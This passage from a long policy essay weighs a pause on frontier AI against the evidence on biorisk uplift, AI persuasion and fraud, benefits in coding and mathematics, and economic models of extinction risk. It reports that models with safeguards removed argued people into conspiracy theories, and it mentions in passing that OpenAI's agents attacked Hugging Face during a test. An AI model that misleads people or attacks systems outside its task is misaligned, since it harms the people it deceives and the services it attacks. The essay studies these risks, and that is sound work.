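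Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and respond better to badly worded questions. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how much current models would help the same novices. A repeat with these models would probably find more uplift, but nobody has yet published a comparable laboratory trial. The company Reflection writes in *Beam Model Technical Report* that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

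Written tests suggest much greater uplift than the laboratory trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the laboratory trial, had already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 such questions, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. The novices used older models, but they may also have failed to get answers that those models could have given.

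The newest trial with novices is Reflection's own test of Beam, published in November. Participants tried to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. They did not know which model they had. Specialists graded the plans on 14 points that a successful plan would need to cover. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the trial can't support that conclusion because it had few participants, one extreme result and no laboratory work. It is more useful for comparing Beam with Kimi K3, though such a small sample could easily hide a difference between them.

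### Help for trained biologists

People with some training can ask more precise questions and spot wrong answers, so they may gain more than novices. However, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Anthropic detected no significant uplift in 2024 when it gave 30 experts access to Claude 3. A laboratory study with eight people in 2025 also found no evidence of uplift. But in a controlled trial in 2025, Anthropic measured uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4.

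Anthropic's 2026 safety report on Mythos Preview describes a clearer effect on experts. In tests with 33 PhD-level biologists, those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for catastrophic biological scenarios, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. Anthropic has changed its tasks and models over the years, so its results don't form a reliable trend, but they suggest that recent models help experts with planning.

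Published trials have not yet established whether AI models also help experts with laboratory work, which is a more important question than whether they help novices. Experts are few compared with novices, but they already have the manual skill that novices lack. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which covers help with novel weapons, accounts for this by including teams with expert support.

Some specialists who test chatbots for AI companies are already alarmed by the answers. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that one chatbot answered questions about a possible attack that he "hadn't thought to ask it" (SFist, *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Relman is well placed to recognise a dangerous idea,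 but his account is hard to weigh because nobody tested whether the plan would work or whether a novice could have got the same answers.

### Whether physical barriers dominate

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching others and failing repeatedly. Published instructions have existed for decades, but even moving small amounts of liquid accurately takes practice. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, gives this view some support. Models did better at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence than on questions that depended on an expert's feel for the best approach.

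Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that someone with a 50% chance of succeeding at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all, so help with only one step achieves little.

A long chain of steps doesn't by itself make a model's help negligible, because small gains at every step multiply. If the 1.4-fold gain estimated from the laboratory trial applied to all seven steps, the chance of success at each would rise from 50% to 70%, and the chance of completing the whole chain would rise from 0.8% to about 8%. This is only an illustration, since the estimate is uncertain and the trial did not cover obtaining materials or using a weapon.

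Attackers may also get around the need for skill by paying others to do parts of the laboratory work, and automated laboratories could eventually do more of it. These services create records and involve people who might notice something wrong, so they give defenders another chance to stop an attack.

As in Bostrom's urn argument, the risk depends heavily on how rarely people have both the motive and the means for an attack. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit concerned with long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people who want to commit terrorism rarely have the skills and resources for a biological attack. Amodei, quoted in the same article, replies that AI could supply the skill.

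In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found fivefold uplift. So they expect the risk of an outbreak to grow much less than novices' success in the laboratory, though a doubling would still be serious. The forecasters had very little history of such outbreaks to go on, and they had overestimated how many novices would finish the trial.

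As of October 2026, there was no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project or made a pathogen by itself, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. Sceptics are probably right that current models can't turn a complete beginner into a successful attacker. There is less reason to be confident that the same holds for trained people, or for models that no longer give the wrong advice that held novices back in 2025.

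### How defence differs from software

Vaccines are the closest thing biology has to a software patch, but they take far longer to produce. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation. An outbreak that began with 100 cases and doubled every week would pass a million in 14 weeks.

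Attackers also face greater obstacles in biology than in computing. Someone attacking a computer can try an exploit thousands of times at almost no cost and learn at once whether it worked, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow, buy more materials after each failure, and avoid infection. These delays give the early defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend more time to work, and at least one of them, DNA screening, is software that a limited number of companies can update.

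A head start is less useful in biology than it was to Mozilla, which could repair flaws already in its browser. A month with a stronger biology model would not let a vaccine company prepare for a virus that nobody has designed yet. A short delay before general release would do little, but staged access can still help if developers restrict the riskiest abilities to vetted users for years, or indefinitely, while others improve ventilation, disease detection and vaccine production.

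Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that in November 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

Physical work slows the development of both medicines and weapons. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Automating experiments would therefore speed up the search for treatments, but it would also remove part of the protection against weapons that sceptics rely on. However, a well-run automated laboratory can check its customers and their orders, which is harder to do when people work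 at a private bench.

A halt to further development of general frontier models would cover only part of this risk. Small design models trained on good biological data can already propose working phages, and they need far less computing power than the leading chatbots. The halt would stop general models from getting better at explaining, troubleshooting and running those tools, but developers could keep improving the tools unless the rule covered them separately.

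## Persuasion and fraud

Language models can now adapt a written message well to a particular listener, a skill useful for both public health and fraud. A nurse talking to a parent who is hesitant about a vaccine finds out what worries that parent and answers it, and a fraudster posing as the parent's bank works in much the same way. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, call the power to persuade "fundamentally dual-use" and note that researchers have used models to address scepticism about vaccines and climate change. Misusing this ability requires no laboratory work of the kind that slows the development of biological weapons, because most of the harm comes from the conversation itself.

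### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that AI persuasion can be beneficial comes from a study of belief in conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could hardly change such beliefs. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to describe it and give their reasons. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about something else. Both groups rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

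In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, an effect of 1.15 standard deviations. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more, or 0.79 standard deviations. The reduction was about a fifth of the original belief, and the researchers found no significant recovery when they questioned the first experiment's participants again after ten days and two months. Most people still leaned towards their theory, though. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had argued with the model ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

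Later experiments found similar or somewhat smaller effects. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) measured a fall of 10 points, and it made no difference whether they introduced the model as an AI or as an expert. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. Belief fell by 10.9 points with GPT-4. In a second experiment, with the much newer GPT-5.2, it fell by about 13 points more than in a control group. It fell by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoning. Halving the length of the replies, or presenting the conversation as a debate, made no detectable difference.

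*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) extended the method to another group of beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on all of these studies, so a replication by an independent team would still be valuable.

### The same method in reverse

Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could be due to chance. The version with safeguards was almost as persuasive in both directions. People also rated the model that misled them as more informative. Accurate arguments produced large shifts more often, with 16% of people moving by 40 points or more when the version without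 safeguards argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

A simple safeguard made GPT-4o less effective at promoting the theory but left it effective at arguing against it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9 when promoting the theory, and still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against it. It still misled people, largely by selecting and arranging true facts to suggest a false conclusion. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in 88% to 97% of conversations.

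Developers can therefore make a model much less useful for spreading falsehoods without making it worse at correcting them. This works only while they control the model's instructions, and they lose that control once its weights are public. Corrections also help after a model has misled people. When a model went back over its false claims with them, their belief fell below its starting point. But a correction doesn't recover money that someone has already sent to a criminal.

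### Models against professional persuaders

How much AI adds to the danger depends partly on how well people can persuade without it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint since revised, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a model or a human who tried to change their mind, then rated the proposal again. They didn't know which they were talking to, and a typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

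| Human persuaders | Number | Change in attitude, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points after the coaching.

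The debaters matched the model only when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. Without those limits, the model wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. The limits cut the model's checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Its advantage seems to come mostly from the volume of information, so the results may not carry over to speech, where nobody can deliver 300 words almost at once. The text format also put the canvassers at a disadvantage if they were used to talking to people in person.

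In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, asked people to give the charity part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the model increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The 14.7 pence gap is well established, but the researchers' claim that the model was more than three times as effective is less certain because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Donating part of a small bonus is also very different from sending one's savings to a stranger.

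When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation after four and a half months. The change in conspiracy beliefs lasted better, though that follow-up covered only two months. Fading influence is a problem for a politician who wants lasting support or a doctor who wants a patient to keep taking a medicine, but it gives little protection against fraud, which has to work only until the victim pays.

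### Scale, later training and prompting

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, investigated what makes a model persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. To isolate the effect of scale, measured by pretraining computation, they gave open models of different sizes the same training after pretraining. They also built a reward model, a program that learned from earlier conversations to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would be most persuasive.

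| Change | Estimated gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.6 points |
| A hundred times as much | 3.2 points |
| Newer later training of GPT-4o, at the same presumed size | 3.5 points |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model personal information about the listener | 0.4 points |

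One update to GPT-4o's later training thus made more difference than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in scale. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so this comparison is less controlled than the others. The result for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, is stronger evidence. The reward model raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated 50 times as much computation to train.

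Personal data made messages only a little more persuasive, despite widespread worry about targeted propaganda. Replying to what the listener said helped far more, since a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message.

Changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more convincing. A model that has to produce many claims probably runs out of good ones. Even a well-meaning health service could misinform its patients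 if it trained a chatbot only to persuade.

### What the fraud figures separate

None of these experiments tested fraud, so the evidence on it comes from victims' reports. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center gave AI its own section for the first time in its report on 2025. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, the center counted 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* puts all reported losses at $20.877 billion, up 26% from the previous year. AI-linked complaints accounted for about 4% of those losses. Total losses rose by roughly $4.3 billion, so AI would explain only about a fifth of the rise even if it had caused all the AI-linked losses and all of them were new.

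The real share may well be higher. The FBI thinks its AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote to them. Better persuasion could also help criminals carry out investment scams, business email fraud, false technical support, romance fraud and impersonation of officials, which together make up about three-quarters of the losses that IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, lists by type of crime.

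British figures show a much steeper rise. City of London Police report that cases in which victims identified AI as a factor rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, and losses from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Some of this increase could come from victims becoming more likely to suspect AI. The losses are also small compared with the £1.28 billion that criminals stole through payment fraud in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms*, which summarises a report by the banking trade body UK Finance.

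Tennant's *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* attributes the growth of fraud "in large part" to AI. That could be true, but the police figure is less than 1% of the UK Finance total, and the two organisations count different cases over different periods. None of these figures, British or American, measures what criminals would have stolen without AI.

### What a limit on larger models would change

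If later training and prompting matter more than scale, a limit on larger models would leave much of this harm in place. Existing models already out-argue champion debaters in text, and a criminal can retrain a small open-weight model to be more persuasive. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but with official approval it would still allow another model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, which took about 7.5 × 10²³. In other fields too, a limit on training computation misses improvements made after that training. For the same reason, a halt would lose little of the benefit. GPT-4 Turbo was already good at talking people out of conspiracy theories in 2024.

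Scale still has some effect on persuasion, and stronger models may prove more persuasive than these estimates suggest. In Costello and colleagues' last experiment, the three newer models that complied raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points, compared with about 12 for GPT-4o in an earlier experiment. Those models differ from GPT-4o in their later training as well as their size, so the experiment can't show which caused the difference.

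A more serious objection is that persuasiveness may matter less than reach. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive each message is, and that scams have always been limited by the number of people available to run them. Suppose a gang contacts 1,000 people and 1% of them pay. A model that was 50% more persuasive would raise the number of victims from 10 to 15, but an agent that contacted 20,000 people with the original success rate would raise it to 200.

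Existing models can hold many conversations at once, so some of that extra reach does not require more capable models. More capable agents could also do the work around the conversation, such as finding likely victims, opening accounts, keeping up a false identity for months and moving the money. The experiments do not measure how large this effect would be, because the researchers recruited and paid every listener. This effect is still a better reason to limit growth than the prospect of more eloquent models, because it depends on agents' general ability to carry out long tasks.

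Agents would still have to get past identity checks on messaging services and fraud controls at banks. Nearly half of Britain's payment fraud losses in 2025 came from transfers that victims authorised themselves, so a bank that delays a suspicious payment can prevent the loss even after the victim has been persuaded to send it.

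## What more capable models would add to the benefits

Because a halt would leave today's models in use, the lost benefits are the difference between what people could do with stronger models and what they will eventually do with existing ones. That difference is small if firms and laboratories have barely begun to use existing models, and large if the most valuable work is beyond what any of these models can do.

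### Unused value in existing models

In a July 2026 Census Bureau survey, 22% of US firms reported using AI. This measures how widely AI is used, not how much anyone gains from it, since a firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated half its work. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, which covers results, found that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. That share includes firms reporting even a trivial effect, and managers may misjudge how much AI contributed.

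Research on software development shows in more detail where the gains go. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. These developers adopted three kinds of AI tool: programs that complete a line of code, agents that write code alongside a person, and agents that work alone. The study matched each adopter with a similarly active user from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

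| What developers produced | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Sets of changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. More new apps appeared in three of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them, and the data don't show which.

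Demirer and colleagues blame a weak link. Somebody has to review code, combine it with other people's work and decide to release it, and writing code faster doesn't speed up those jobs. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human work that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose that a stage of production combines AI-assisted code, A, with human review, H, in equal weights, and that both start at 1. Then

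output = (A⁻³/2 + H⁻³/2)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code (A) raises output by 21%, and even infinite code raises it by only 26%. Doubling both code and review (H) doubles output. The equal weights are invented, but the gain from code alone has a ceiling whatever the weights are. A stronger model that only wrote code faster would add very little, but one that could do the reviewing would remove the shortage of review.

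The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) uses a different method and arrives at a much lower figure. It estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised the output of online code by only 3.6%. The 3.6% seems to be an average over all developers, while Demirer and colleagues followed people who chose to adopt the tools, so both estimates could be right.

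### Whether adoption depends on better models

The unused value of existing models reduces the losses from a halt only if people can obtain it without stronger models. Demirer and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they can. Line completion alone raised releases by 10%, while all three kinds of tool together raised them by 30%. The gains also followed the launches of major models. The researchers expect further gains to depend partly on whether future models write code that needs less review.

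Reliability can matter a great deal to a firm deciding whether to adopt AI. Suppose a clerk takes ten minutes to process an invoice and six minutes to check one that a model has processed. If every invoice needs checking, the firm saves 40% of the clerk's time. If the model becomes reliable enough for the clerk to check only one invoice in ten, checking takes an average of 0.6 minutes per invoice and the firm saves 94%. Even a slight improvement in the model may therefore be enough to make reorganising the office worthwhile.

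Other obstacles would remain with a better model. A hospital would still have to connect it to patients' records, and a bank would still have to decide who answers for its mistakes. McKinsey's figure stayed at 37% while models improved considerably, which suggests that obstacles like these matter. Developers can also make an existing model more reliable at one job with further training or better software around it, which a limit on large training runs would still allow. The employer in my invoice clerk example might get its 94% that way.

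### Results that needed newer models

Mathematics provides better evidence that some benefits need a stronger model, because researchers can try unsolved problems on successive models. OpenAI did this for more than a year and reports, in a post on how it tracks progress, that groundbreaking results began only once it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Lower log-perplexity means better prediction of the next piece of text. On the same test, which uses OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next piece rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. This improvement in prediction was modest compared with the change in what the models could do.

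In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In August it released results on long-standing open problems, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The most famous result came on 8 September, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that the standard equations for flowing fluids can break down. The question had been open for roughly 90 years.

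International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the proof and produced about 130 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The amount of effort may therefore explain part of the achievement, and an older model might also have solved more problems with 10,000 agents.

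The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that by 22 September mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it needed serious rewriting before it could help the field. This limits the practical benefit for now. A deeper understanding of the equations could help engineers build better models of turbulence, but knowing that the equations can break down does not provide that understanding.

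Mathematicians were also already close to a solution. Martin Hairer, a mathematician, told NPR that everyone expected this to be the next Millennium Prize Problem to fall, so the model may only have found a few years sooner what people would have found anyway. Even that is disputed, because two researchers working on the problem accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies.

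OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. If each group answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. Nobody outside the company can calculate the actual rate without a list of the failures, which Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked OpenAI to publish.

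Some of the papers have been checked more thoroughly than others. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI concedes that some of the others may be wrong. It withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 papers, about 2% of the total, are only the ones in which people have found faults. Sutherland expects most of the papers to be correct or repairable and a few to contain serious errors. Even when a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims and decide whether the result matters.

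Mathematics therefore has the same weak link as software. OpenAI estimates that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. A specialist who needed two weeks to understand each manuscript would take about 28 years to read all 722. A stronger model would add to the backlog of unread manuscripts unless it also wrote clearer proofs. Clearer proofs would be a benefit too, and producing them might require a stronger model.

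The 11-day port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, suggests that newer models can also take on very large software projects. The port is weaker evidence about software that nobody has designed yet, because the old program already defined what the new one had to do.

All of these results came from models that already exist, so a halt that let OpenAI keep using its mathematical model would prevent only the results that need its successors. In a post that argues for shared limits on development, OpenAI says it expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. It also reports that transformative abilities in both mathematics and cybersecurity emerged below 0.8. The next improvement in prediction could again advance both fields.

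### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists have tried to put the benefits of growth and the danger into one calculation. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ (delta) of extinction. The society can stop whenever it likes and then keeps the income it has reached. One more year is worthwhile as long as

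δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States, where a typical estimate of the value of a year of life is $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000.

Jones sets g at 10%, several times the usual growth rate, as a deliberately generous assumption about AI. Suppose δ is 1%. The society should then continue until v has risen to g/δ, which is 10. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing (economists call this log utility), v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 when that logarithm is 4, at about 55 times today's consumption, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the society accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer.

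If δ is 2%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below today's v of 6, so the society should stop at once. The answer changes from continuing to stopping at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones made up both the 1% and the 2%, and points out that both are well within our uncertainty about the true risk. Anyone who uses the model to defend continued growth or a halt has in effect assumed the answer by choosing δ.

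A smaller benefit can also reverse the decision to continue. If existing models could supply half of the extra growth, stronger ones would add only 5% a year. With δ still at 1%, g/δ would again be 5, and the society should stop even though the danger had not increased. Evidence about how much unused value existing models hold therefore matters as much to this calculation as evidence about risk.

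Jones also finds that the answer depends on how much people value extra wealth once they are rich. If that value falls faster than in the log case (a curvature of 2 instead of 1), the society runs the AI for only 4.5 years at a 1% yearly risk. Longer lives change the result far more than extra money does. In a second version with the same curvature, where the society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for faster growth alone, but up to 29% if AI also halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%. By the same formula, cutting the death rate to only 0.9% would raise the acceptable risk to about 10%. The case for stronger models may therefore depend more on whether better medicines require them than on anything they do for office work.

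Jones wrote about extinction, but his first formula also applies to misuse, because the death of 10% of people counts the same in it as a 10% chance that everyone dies. The hypothetical engineered pandemic from the case for a halt has one million expected deaths among eight billion people, which is a 0.0125% risk to each person. At a v of 6, a permanent 0.075% rise in everyone's consumption would compensate for that risk.

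This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a halt only because of misuse. But the calculation applies American values to the whole world and assumes that the gain reaches everyone, which is doubtful when extra software hasn't yet attracted more users. It also lets a small gain for billions of people outweigh a million violent deaths, a trade many people would reject.

### Delay for a safer launch

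In Jones's simple model, people can only use AI or stop, which leaves out the possibility that they might make it safer while they wait. Nick Bostrom's urn of inventions supports a case for caution, but he reaches a rather different conclusion about timing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence might cure ageing and disease.

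He first compares an immediate launch with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. That threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If life expectancy rose from 40 to 60 years instead, the threshold would be 33%, and if a stronger model added only one year, it would be 2.4%. So Bostrom's 97% can't be used to judge how much risk is worth taking for the next chatbot. He also doubts that systems just short of human level would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials.

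His next model adds delay. The risk of a launch starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r as safety research advances, while people continue to die at a rate m₀ (1/40 a year) instead of the lower rate m₁ (1/1,400) that they would enjoy after a successful launch. The delay that maximises expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. For a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives these delays:

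| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 2% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if research is very fast. Longer delays make sense when research moves at a moderate pace or the starting risk is higher. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is more than nine years.

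Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment. If he is right, a halt at today's level would come too early. His argument resembles Amodei's claim that only capable models can teach researchers about dangerous behaviour. However, Bostrom assumes the burst of progress, and in his models he also assumes that the catastrophe would happen at launch. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a developer that rushes to build a system may run part of the risk before its planned pause.

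The other large assumption is ethical. Bostrom counts only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the conclusion outright, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". Including future people usually favours caution, because extinction would also prevent their lives, but Jones found an exception. In his version with unlimited wealth and the stronger curvature, giving more weight to the future cut the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when death rates stayed the same, but raised it from 30% to 91% when AI halved death rates, since every later generation would also live longer.

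Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that it would be rational for people who care only about their own survival to accept more. This is a reason not to leave the timing to a few executives, even if they risk dying with everyone else.

### Postponed benefits and lost lives

A temporary halt postpones many benefits without destroying them. A theorem that mathematicians learn in 2029 instead of 2027 is nearly as useful, and a firm that automates its invoices two years late loses only two years' savings. But people who die or suffer in the meantime can't recover what they lost.

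Even so, a delay causes only the deaths that the next model would have helped to prevent, not all of the roughly 7 million that will occur during Anthropic's six-week postponement at Bostrom's rate. Suppose a stronger model would lead to treatments that save a million lives a year. If a one-year halt makes every treatment arrive a year late, a million more people die. The number is lower if laboratories and trial centres already have more promising drugs than they can test, because some of the model's discoveries would have had to wait anyway.

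Delay would also harm some people more than others. Old and sick people have the least time to wait, and Bostrom argues that poor people have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch than people who are comfortable. In his models, giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the optimal delay.

A halt may also last longer than anyone intended. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become permanent in practice, because each new group of decision-makers may find a reason to wait a little longer. With the same invented treatments, a one-year halt would lead to up to a million deaths, and a 30-year halt to up to 30 million. If a halt planned for one year has a 10% chance of lasting 30, the expected toll is up to 3.9 million deaths, almost four times that of a halt that ends on schedule.

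## Whether harmful use can be blocked while useful use continues

If a developer can turn away criminals and still serve everyone else, fear of misuse is a weak reason to withhold a stronger model. Otherwise, society has to accept the harm, defend the targets or limit the model. Developers have five main tools for separating harmful from useful use: training models to refuse, filtering requests and answers, monitoring accounts, vetting users, and removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. All five obstruct some legitimate work and miss some harmful work.

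### The misuse-use trade-off

Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, which Anderljung and Hazell call the misuse-use trade-off. The two ratios in their test for a restriction each have two parts. The value ratio compares what is at stake on each side:

(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

The targetedness ratio compares how the restriction affects each side:

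(share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a misuse caught ÷ average effect on a use caught)

The product is the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so a restriction does more good than harm if the product is above 1. (Anderljung and Hazell's verbal definition of targetedness turns the fraction upside down, but their formula has it this way.)

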